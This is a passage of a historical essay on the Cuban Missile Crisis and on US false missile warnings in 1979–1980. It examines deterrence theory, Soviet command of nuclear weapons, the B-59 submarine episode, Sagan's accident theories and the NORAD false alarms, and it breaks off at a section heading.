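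Statsenko's report also helps answer Allison's question of why crews who had shipped the missiles in secret then built visible sites. They had moved the missiles only at night, wearing Cuban uniforms, memorising their commands in Spanish and staging fake road accidents as cover. Allison's explanation, that the army followed its routines, was partly right. The army brought its usual methods, and its camouflage nets were the wrong colour for Cuba. But Statsenko's men did try to hide the sites, and failed because they had few trees, little time and too much concrete to cover. We don't need to suppose that Khrushchev was sending a clever signal or that Moscow was divided.

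### Whether deterrence caused the crisis

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Lebow and Stein used this history to argue against the theory, claiming that deterrence had helped provoke the challenge it was meant to prevent. Washington had stationed the Jupiters near the Soviet border, advertised its nuclear superiority and threatened Castro. American officials thought these moves were restraining an aggressive rival, but Khrushchev saw them as aggression and responded by sending missiles to Cuba.

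The best reply to the claim that deterrence provoked the deployment is that much of what frightened Khrushchev was not deterrence. Attempts to overthrow Castro were meant to change the status quo, and no deterrence theorist would expect them to reassure Khrushchev. When he decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, no one had clearly told him not to. Kennedy's first public warning came on 4 September, more than three months after the Presidium signed the plan and five days before the first six missiles reached the port of Casilda. A warning that late can hardly have provoked the decision, and it is poor evidence of whether an earlier one would have prevented it.

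That reply works for the covert campaign and the September warnings but not for the Jupiters, which were an ordinary deterrent meant to protect NATO allies. Nor does it answer Lebow and Stein's best example, Khrushchev's own missiles. He tried to protect Cuba by putting nuclear missiles there and nearly brought about the invasion he feared. Even so, he came away with a promise that the United States would not invade, so his deterrent can be counted as a success, though a reckless one. Deterrent threats can provoke, but the record does not support the stronger view that American deterrence was the main cause of the crisis.

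### What each side knew

By 22 October Statsenko's division had 7,956 people in Cuba, with 36 warheads and 42 missiles, six of them for training. It was part of a larger force that included infantry and air defence. Two of the division's five regiments were meant to have longer-range missiles, which never arrived. All 24 launchers of the other three regiments were usable by 27 October, but they would have needed 10 to 16 hours to fire after receiving the order.

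Kennedy's advisers had counted launchers from the air, but they had not seen any warheads and had to assume they were in Cuba. They suspected, but did not know, that there were also tactical nuclear weapons on the island, and they did not know that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Any estimate they made of the losses from an invasion therefore left out weapons that might have been used against it.

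American analysts were better at predicting what Moscow would do at sea. An intelligence estimate of 20 October, recorded in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would not use force to push its ships through a blockade. But the analysts misjudged the more important question of whether the missiles would stay. An assessment from about 25 October, in the State Department records, predicted that Moscow would probably keep them in place while it waited to see whether Washington would trade bases or use more force. On 25 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that he might have to dismantle them.

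Khrushchev was no better informed than Kennedy. According to Blanton, he acted as his own intelligence analyst and rarely consulted the KGB on decisions about the United States, preferring to question prominent American visitors. While he was deciding about tactical weapons for Cuba, the visitor was the poet Robert Frost. During the crisis, the KGB, which claimed to have well-placed sources in Washington, passed on false reports of an invasion from a bartender at the National Press Club.

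The second of the five assumptions, that each side knows the other's stakes and forces, therefore fails on almost every detail. Both leaders did know that a war would ruin them, which was the one thing Brodie thought mattered. But nobody knew how likely war was. Kennedy put the chance at one in three or worse, while Blanton reports that Bundy guessed one in 100. With the values in the earlier worked example, standing firm would have been rational only at Bundy's estimate.

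### The price of withdrawal

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the Presidium's sessions. The text of Kennedy's speech reached Moscow shortly before he gave it, and when the Presidium resumed on the morning of 23 October, it called back most of the ships that had not yet reached Cuba. Two days later Khrushchev said the missiles might have to be removed. Aleksei Serov's notes, now at the Wilson Center Digital Archive, record Khrushchev's reasoning that "if we fire, they will also fire." In return he wanted a pledge that the Americans would not attack Cuba, which he thought a fair exchange, and all his colleagues agreed. Malin's shorter notes, in the same archive, add that Khrushchev would let UN inspectors verify the dismantling.

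That is Brodie's argument almost word for word, and Khrushchev made it in private, with no reason to please deterrence theorists. He said much the same in another remark that October. *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Haas, 2023) quotes him reflecting that what mattered was "to save those who might die if the conflict continues."

The notes offer some support for the more ambitious models. On 27 October Khrushchev said he did not think the Americans would bring themselves to attack at once. He then wanted to ask for more, saying that if the United States also gave up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". The letter he dictated that day made this extra demand only for Turkey. By the next day an American plane had been shot down and its pilot killed, and Kennedy had offered the pledge not to invade Cuba. The Wilson Center Digital Archive notes for 28 October show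 Khrushchev agreeing to dismantle the missiles, with an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked. This roughly fits Ellsberg's idea of critical risk, which predicts that a leader will ask for more when war looks unlikely and settle when it looks close.

The fit is imperfect because Khrushchev had also said on 25 October that the Americans would not attack Cuba, yet he was willing then to accept a smaller concession. The notes are too brief to distinguish fear of a deliberate attack from fear of losing control.

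Kennedy was willing to concede more than Khrushchev had asked for on 25 October. An adviser had told him on 20 October that he would have to be ready to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy, since the Russians would not leave Cuba for nothing. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that Robert Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He added that removing the Jupiter missiles would take four or five months and that the president could not discuss it in public, because doing so would tear NATO apart.

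Khrushchev may not have needed Kennedy's private promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On 25 October, two days before Kennedy made it, the Presidium had been ready to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba without it. In the notes of 28 October, Dobrynin's report of the promise appears only after the decision to dismantle the missiles and the letter to Kennedy, though the order of items in minutes is weak evidence of what Khrushchev had already heard. Khrushchev could have held out for a public trade if he had known how far Kennedy would go, and Kennedy might have kept the Jupiters if he had known what the Presidium had decided. With that information they would have settled earlier, and perhaps on different terms.

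Lebow and Stein thought Dobrynin's cable damaged the usual account of compellence. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviet government would undoubtedly respond somewhere in Europe, and the war that followed would kill millions. Someone making a threat does not normally volunteer how much he would lose by carrying it out. Lebow and Stein concluded that Kennedy was asking for help in avoiding a war, and that combining pressure with concession worked where threats alone might have failed.

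In the same conversation, Robert Kennedy also said that a chain reaction would be hard to stop, that some generals were "itching for a fight", and that the situation might get out of control. This is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Both readings are plausible because Kennedy was doing both things at once, and either way he had good reason to believe what he was saying.

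Khrushchev then tried to put the understanding about Turkey in a letter, which Robert Kennedy handed back on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, quotes Kennedy as saying that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career". Blanton wonders whether the planners of the Vietnam War would have trusted gradual pressure less if the public had known of the trade. This seems doubtful for Bundy and McNamara, who argued hardest for gradual pressure, since both were in the room when President Kennedy approved the offer. The question applies better to Lyndon Johnson, the vice-president who later ordered the bombing, since Bundy did not list him among the nine people present.

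### Who decided

The American side fits the assumption of unified choice only in that one man had the final say. ExCom argued all day on 27 October, and Kennedy then decided on the most important concession with a smaller group, who agreed to tell nobody else. The other ExCom members went on advising him without knowing what he had offered.

The Soviet record is closer to the theory than Allison expected. Khrushchev's second letter added a demand about Turkey, and ExCom's members could not tell which letter was the real offer. Rusk later recalled wondering whether a general or Politburo member might be holding a pistol to Khrushchev's head. According to the notes of 27 October in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev dictated the letter himself and every colleague supported him, so the new demand was his own decision to ask for more.

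Malin may have left some disagreement out of his notes, and men who had watched Khrushchev brush Mikoyan aside had little reason to speak up. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, one of their charges was adventurism in Cuba. A state can act as a single player because one man dominates it, but nobody is then well placed to tell him that palm trees would not hide the missiles. Khrushchev's dominance helped the first assumption hold but weakened the second.

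### How they read each other

Khrushchev understood the blockade much as Kennedy meant it, but the two governments misread most of the other important signals. Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to restrain the United States, while Washington saw preparations for a threat to American cities. When Soviet officials heard on 22 October that Kennedy was about to speak, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, called the speech a pre-election stunt. Before the text arrived, the Presidium had come to fear an attack on Cuba and was discussing which weapons its troops might use against a landing. Malinovsky persuaded his colleagues to wait a few hours.

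Robert Kennedy's warning about the generals also changed in the retelling. Dobrynin's cable mentions hotheads who wanted to fight. In Khrushchev's memoir, the president is afraid that the military will overthrow him. Rusk insisted that there had never been any such danger, and thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood or misused the remark. Nobody knows which version Khrushchev had in mind on 28 October. If it was the stronger one, he gave way partly because of a warning of a coup that Robert Kennedy had not given.

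Even allies misread each other. On 26 October Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, more probably an air strike than an invasion. If the Americans did invade to occupy the island, he wrote, that would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever" in an act of legitimate self-defence, in the Kennedy Library's translation (Castro, *Fidel Castro's Letter*). The translation of the Russian text (Castro 1962, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*) is milder and describes a moment for "considering" it. Khrushchev took the letter as a proposal to strike first and answered that this would have started a thermonuclear war, as UPI (1990) reported when *Le Monde* printed the letters. In both translations, Castro's proposal applied only if the Americans invaded.

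Castro had urged a nuclear strike on the United States, and rational deterrence theory barely addresses a player like him. Its models of the crisis have two governments that both fear war above everything else. Castro was a third party with much less influence over the outcome and apparently less fear of war. On 28 October, after settling without consulting him, Khrushchev wrote to him that the agreement would protect Cuba "from invasion and war" (Khrushchev 1962, *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*). Castro felt betrayed. Khrushchev had insisted in May on keeping the missiles under Soviet command, so in October the decision to launch them rested with a man who was afraid to use them.

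## What soldiers, pilots and submarine crews did in October 1962

Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war could prevent the use only of weapons he controlled, and officers thousands of miles from Moscow held many of those he had sent to the Caribbean. The Nuclear Museum, an American history museum, counts 162 Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba, but that total adds up only if it includes four torpedoes on submarines and 24 warheads that never left their ship. The rest were 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles Kennedy had discovered and 98 tactical warheads, meant for the battlefield, which he had not discovered.

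### The tactical warheads

According to the National Security Archive (2013), 80 of the tactical warheads were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and six were bombs for aircraft. American analysts took the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Kennedy that the enemy "may use nuclear weapons to repel invasion", in a memo quoted in Ploughshares' *13 Days, 50 years Later*. But the Pentagon assumed that the enemy would not use them when it estimated 18,500 American casualties in an invasion. McNamara learned about the warheads in Havana in 1992 from Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the operation, and interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly.

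Historians still dispute whether the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, could have used these weapons on his own authority. On 8 September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let him do so if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow, but Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. Gribkov maintained that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left, and other veterans agreed. The United States had a very similar policy of conditional permission at the time. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, argues that Pliyev had no such authority at any point in the crisis.

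The surviving orders favor Kramer's account. On the night of 22 October the Presidium considered using tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, but the notes in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No 60* (1962) end with an instruction that the forces "initially should not use atomic weaponry". That night, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), Malinovsky ordered Pliyev, code-named Pavlov, to repel any landing with everything except the nuclear weapons. On 26 October, Kramer reports, Pliyev cabled that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow rejected both. The next afternoon Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev was "prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow.

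The National Security Archive treats this last cable as indirect evidence that field commanders thought they already had permission. The cable fits Kramer's account at least as well, because officers who believe they have permission do not usually ask for it.

Nothing physical enforced the ban on firing the tactical weapons, though Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to fire them. If the Americans had landed and cut his communications, the ban would have held only if officers under attack had kept obeying it. Some of them had little wish to fight. According to a KGB report quoted in the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), one officer told a comrade on the voyage that the best thing to do on meeting Americans was to surrender. An invasion would have made the ban much harder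 to maintain, but the National Security Archive goes too far in concluding that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo, since their latest orders forbade it.

The danger continued after the settlement of 28 October. Soviet troops were still unloading tactical warheads that night, because Moscow planned to leave them in Cuba. Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev sent to Havana, at first proposed to give the remaining weapons to the Cubans once Cuban troops had learned to use them. He changed his mind after Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American planes and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited the transfer, though he had probably made the law up. The last warheads left on 1 December, on a ship whose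 cargo American intelligence did not know.

### Two U-2 flights

On 27 October Major Rudolf Anderson flew a U-2 over eastern Cuba to photograph Soviet positions. Two of Pliyev's deputies could not reach their commander and ordered an air-defence crew to fire. The missile killed Anderson. According to Kramer, the rules of engagement let Soviet troops shoot down only attacking planes, and Anderson's was unarmed. Nobody in Moscow had approved the shot, and at first nobody there was sure what had happened. Khrushchev and most of his colleagues wrongly believed that Castro had ordered it.

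The episode was a failure of control, and it could have led to more shooting. ExCom had agreed several days earlier that American aircraft should attack any site that shot down a U-2, and Kennedy now had to hold back that attack. That evening, his brother told Dobrynin that the military was demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire. Malinovsky rebuked Pliyev only mildly, telling him he had been too hasty.

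The same day, another U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, left Alaska for the North Pole on a routine flight, unrelated to Cuba, to collect particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to bring him home. Because of the alert, the F-102s were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their pilots were physically able to fire. Nobody fired, and Maultsby, who had run out of fuel, glided back to Alaska and landed safely.

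No one disobeyed an order in this case. Maultsby was lost, and the men who armed the F-102s followed the procedure for the alert. Kennedy had not known about the flight beforehand and remarked, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." He apparently did not know what weapons the fighters carried either. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

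### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, unaware of the torpedoes, was hunting the submarines. McNamara instructed the Navy to signal to submarines by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades (Burr and Blanton 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). When he explained this to ExCom on 24 October, President Kennedy looked more worried than at any other moment, according to his brother. Washington sent Moscow a notice of the procedure, but the Soviet captains told interviewers from the National Security Archive (2012) that they never received it. John Peterson, who served on one of the American destroyers, recalled that sailors put their grenades in cardboard toilet-paper tubes to make them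 sink further before exploding.

The logs of the destroyers *Beale* and *Cony* record that the ships dropped such charges on 27 October and that B-59 surfaced that evening. American logs could not record what happened inside the submarine, so historians depend on the accounts of men who spoke more than thirty years later.

The best-known witness is Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-interception team. His account first appeared in a newspaper in 1995. A fuller version, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, describes explosions that felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He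 then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a Moscow conference in 1997, and he was angry about the newspaper story. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane turned on powerful searchlights and then fired its cannon. If the captain had dived at once, he would have thought he was at war. But the light blinded him and he could not give orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear torpedo on B-59 or any action of his own.

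Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines, also set the incident on the surface when he described it to the National Security Archive (2022). In his account, Savitsky called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below because the signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not on B-59, so he was repeating what he had heard.

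The recollections of the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, and the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, suggest a way to reconcile these stories. The British magazine Peace News, following Plokhy, reports that both men remembered Savitsky ordering the nuclear torpedo and then agreeing to surface, as Orlov had said. Leonenko also remembered a second order after the plane fired. He said that the *Cony* then signalled an apology, and that Arkhipov saw it and shouted down to stop the preparations. This conflicts with Ketov's belief that the order never got through. Leonenko and Mikhailov were both below and did not see what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the bridge.

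Popular accounts are neater than any of this testimony. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) says that Savitsky needed the consent of the other two senior officers, and that one agreed but Arkhipov refused. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, described a two-to-one vote for launch, with Arkhipov opposed, which failed because it had to be unanimous. Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov described a vote, though Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive thinks that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch order.

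Even the rule Savitsky was supposed to follow is uncertain. The captains reportedly had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack made a hole in the submarine's hull. But on B-130, another of the submarines, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo warned his captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Shumkov had ordered it prepared only to impress the political officer, and told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing it, "because we would go up with it if we did." Aleksei Dubivko, the captain of B-36, recalled an order to stay ready to use conventional weapons, with no mention of the nuclear one.

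The documents therefore confirm the hunt, the charges, the surfacing and the presence of a nuclear torpedo, but not Savitsky's order or Arkhipov's part in stopping it. A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. This omission is weak evidence against Orlov's account, since Arkhipov probably wrote the draft and the commanders had strong reason to hide the incident. Savitsky died before anyone could interview him, and the Russian files on the operation remain closed. Burr and Blanton noted in 2002 that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

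Most likely, Savitsky, the exhausted captain, did call for the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov helped to calm him. Orlov remembered Savitsky controlling his own anger, and in Ketov's version the order never got through. Only in Leonenko's version did Arkhipov halt preparations that had already begun, so it goes too far to conclude that one man's veto saved the world. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident, with worn-out men handling the torpedo among failing machines.

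Moscow did little to help its captains judge the situation. In *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, Dubivko recalls that headquarters sent almost no political news, so he learned of the blockade from American radio. When he surfaced on 31 October, he sent his report 48 times before he got an answer. Back in Moscow, the captains were reprimanded for having been seen, and Dubivko heard that Marshal Andrei Grechko had said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. Another submarine, B-88, left Kamchatka on 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, with orders to attack Pearl Harbor if war broke out.

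### The American alert

The Joint Chiefs of Staff timed a worldwide alert of American forces to begin with Kennedy's speech on 22 October. The alert was at DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels, where 1 means that war is imminent. In the order, which the State Department printed as *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands*, they told commanders to show that they were ready for war but to avoid actions in other areas that might seem provocative. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2. Its commander, General Thomas Power, had authority for the alert, but he decided on his own to announce it to his forces in plain language instead of code, so Soviet listeners could hear it.

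Nobody applied the warning about provocation to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force tested its missiles. During the alert, crews there fitted nuclear warheads to some of the missiles. Before dawn on 26 October, they launched an unarmed long-range missile over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads but not the test, the launch could have looked like the start of an attack, though there is no evidence that Moscow noticed it.

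The alert also continued after the bargain. On 28 October, Riley (1962) told commanders not to relax and passed on the Joint Chiefs' opinion that Khrushchev's offer might be an insincere attempt to gain time (*Telegram 7065 from JCS to CINCLANT, CINCONAD, and CINCSAC*).

A much more alarming story comes from Okinawa, where the United States kept nuclear cruise missiles. In October 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the recollections of John Bordne, a former Air Force missile crewman. He said that on 28 October 1962 his crew received a correctly coded order to launch four missiles. By his account, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, found it odd that the alert had not reached DEFCON 1 and that most of the targets were not in the Soviet Union. Bassett stalled, telephoned for confirmation, and got an order to stand down.

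Historians should treat this claim as unconfirmed. Bassett had died before the story appeared, and nobody has produced an order, log or investigation report, although a valid launch order sent by mistake ought to have left some trace. Other veterans of the missile units told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* later in 2015 that it had not happened. Secrecy might explain the missing paperwork, but not why men who served alongside Bordne reject his account. The evidence for the B-59 incident is much stronger, because several witnesses agree on the main point and naval logs confirm the setting.

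### Two theories of safety

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan used the crisis to test two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. One, high-reliability theory, came from researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that an organisation can avoid serious accidents almost entirely if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for people and equipment, trains staff to make good decisions on the spot, and learns from its mistakes.

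The sociologist Charles Perrow had proposed the opposing view, normal accidents theory, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He thought that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Backups can make this worse by adding more parts that can fail. People also hide errors to avoid blame, so the organisation learns less than it should.

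Sagan asked whether the safety measures of 1962 had caught errors or created them. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm system covered other bases in the region, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for fighters to take off instead. Pilots were already starting their nuclear-armed planes when an officer drove towards the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

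Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while somebody was running a test tape that simulated such an attack. Officers at the air-defence headquarters learned that the report was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion. In both cases, a measure meant to make the country safer caused the scare.

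Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record of American nuclear forces better than high-reliability theory did. He had expected the opposite, because the forces had money, discipline and an obvious motive to be careful. One objection is that no nuclear weapon went off, and that somebody stopped the planes at Volk Field. Todd La Porte, one of the high-reliability researchers, replied that Sagan had overstated their view, because they had never promised that careful organisations would have no accidents.

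It is therefore hard to settle the dispute by counting incidents, because a scare that ends well can be evidence of either a fragile system or a sound one. Sagan's stronger evidence is that senior officials did not hear about many of these incidents and so could not correct the causes. High-reliability theorists expect safe organisations to learn from their errors, which an organisation cannot do if it does not know about them.

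### What the leaders did not control

The theory assumes that forces do only what leaders order, which was only partly true in the crisis. No one used a nuclear weapon without orders, and Pliyev asked for permission and accepted a refusal. But Soviet officers shot down a plane against their rules, and submarine captains had to guess whether there was a war. In the flight towards Siberia and the missile test in California, men followed orders that leaders had failed to cancel because they had forgotten them or never seen them. To control their forces, leaders need to know what those forces are doing as well as be obeyed.

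Schelling's theory of brinkmanship depends on leaders losing some control, as they did in this crisis. The shooting down of Anderson's U-2 fits the theory well. Both governments knew about it within hours, neither leader had wanted it, and it made the danger of waiting obvious. Robert Kennedy mentioned it to Dobrynin that evening, and Khrushchev settled the next day, though he had other reasons too.

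B-59 is harder to fit into the theory. Kennedy knew that his destroyers were harassing Soviet submarines, but not that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes. The Presidium had received a report in September that each would carry one, but with B-59 out of contact, Khrushchev could not know what the destroyers were doing to its crew. Neither leader had enough information to see the danger. A risk that neither side recognises makes war more likely without giving either side a reason to back down.

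Schelling's defenders can argue that he never expected leaders to know the exact odds. He described the brink as a curved slope on which nobody can tell exactly where he will slip, so a prudent leader allows for dangers he cannot see. Kennedy seems to have done so, since the submarines frightened him even though he did not know about their nuclear torpedoes. This defence supports Schelling's warning that a crisis can get out of hand, but it does less to support his advice on how to use a crisis, because a leader who does not know what weapons his ships face cannot choose to run a moderate risk.

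Ignorance could also make the crisis look more dangerous than it was. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Malinovsky had repeatedly forbidden his troops to fire nuclear weapons without orders, so any who suspected that the tactical warheads were in Cuba could have overestimated the risk that they would be used.

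## False missile warnings, 1979–1995

When a radar station reported a missile heading for Tampa in October 1962, American officers found out that the report was false by waiting for the predicted impact. By the late 1970s they could check such a report with satellites and better radars, but they also had a new reason to act on one quickly. Planners had added an option to the nuclear war plan to launch land-based missiles before incoming Soviet missiles could destroy them in their silos. Colonel William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued against the option in autumn 1979. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019).

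### From warning to decision

According to *Epic Incidents of History*, a USENIX conference talk on the false alarms, a missile launched from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine off the coast needed 10 to 15. Satellites gave the earliest warning by detecting the heat of the rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. In their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater considered this double check a critical part of the design. A natural event that looks like a rocket motor to a satellite is unlikely to look like a missile to a radar.

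Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska; the Pentagon; and a reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four. NORAD's computers also analysed the data from every sensor and sent the results to the other three posts, so duty officers there could compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine missile attack with the data they received directly.

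If the data were ambiguous, the posts held a conference call, and there were three levels of call.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

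In October 1977 Jimmy Carter became the first president to join a simulated missile attack conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024).

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Odom, who listened in on threat assessment calls, that one of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his chief, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the impact time was passing. Odom found it chilling to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He added that he could have put Brzezinski and President Carter on the line at once,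 but they would have had only uncertain data to go on.

At first nobody was sure what the radar had detected. Two days later, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely to be the cause, but Hart and Goldwater later attributed the warning to a falling rocket body.

Real launches could also set off the procedure. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles landed in Kamchatka. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

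### Test data on the screens, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, officers at NORAD were preparing for a test. According to the USENIX talk, they loaded a tape of simulated data labelled as a test, but the machine reading it did not connect properly to the communications computer. They tried another tape, this time without labels, and thought it had not connected either. Then a line carrying satellite data dropped out briefly, and the tape machine happened to connect through a backup path. The last real message had been number 001 and the tape began at 002, so the simulated attack continued the sequence.

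General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety*, puts the start of the alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado (10:50 a.m. in Washington). Displays at all four command posts showed a mass attack. According to Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the attack false less than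 six minutes after the first alarm.

By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president was supposed to run a nuclear war, had also taken off, without Carter or Brown aboard.

Brown's figure of over 200 missiles covered only those launched from submarines. The figure of 1,400, which appears in the USENIX talk and in the heading of a collection that the National Security Archive published in 2020, is the total, so most of the missiles in the false warning must have been land-based. A third figure, 2,200, comes from a story about Brzezinski that probably describes a different night and may not describe a real event.

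Accounts also disagree about the alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no one had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to sound reassuring, and officials got some details wrong. In *TNF* (1979), a telegram about the alarm, the State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan showed that there had been none. Still, Brown was writing a top-secret report to a president who could have checked it, so his version is better evidence of what commanders ordered, though some crews may still have heard the warning.

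The heading of the 2020 collection is harder to reconcile with his report. It quotes NORAD as concluding, eight minutes after the missiles appeared, that an "attack was underway". Brown and the State Department both said the all-clear came in under six minutes, and NORAD officers told Hart they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. These officials were all defending the system, but their accounts agree.

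The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown of the alert at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign before NATO's decision on new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, asked whether Americans would not have been concerned by a similar Soviet false alert. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he found the "complacency" about them disturbing.

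In early March 1980, simulated data entered the live system twice more, once when a computer treated a simulated target as real and once when an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that duty officers caught both errors at the missile display stage and that no forces reacted.

### A failed chip, June 1980

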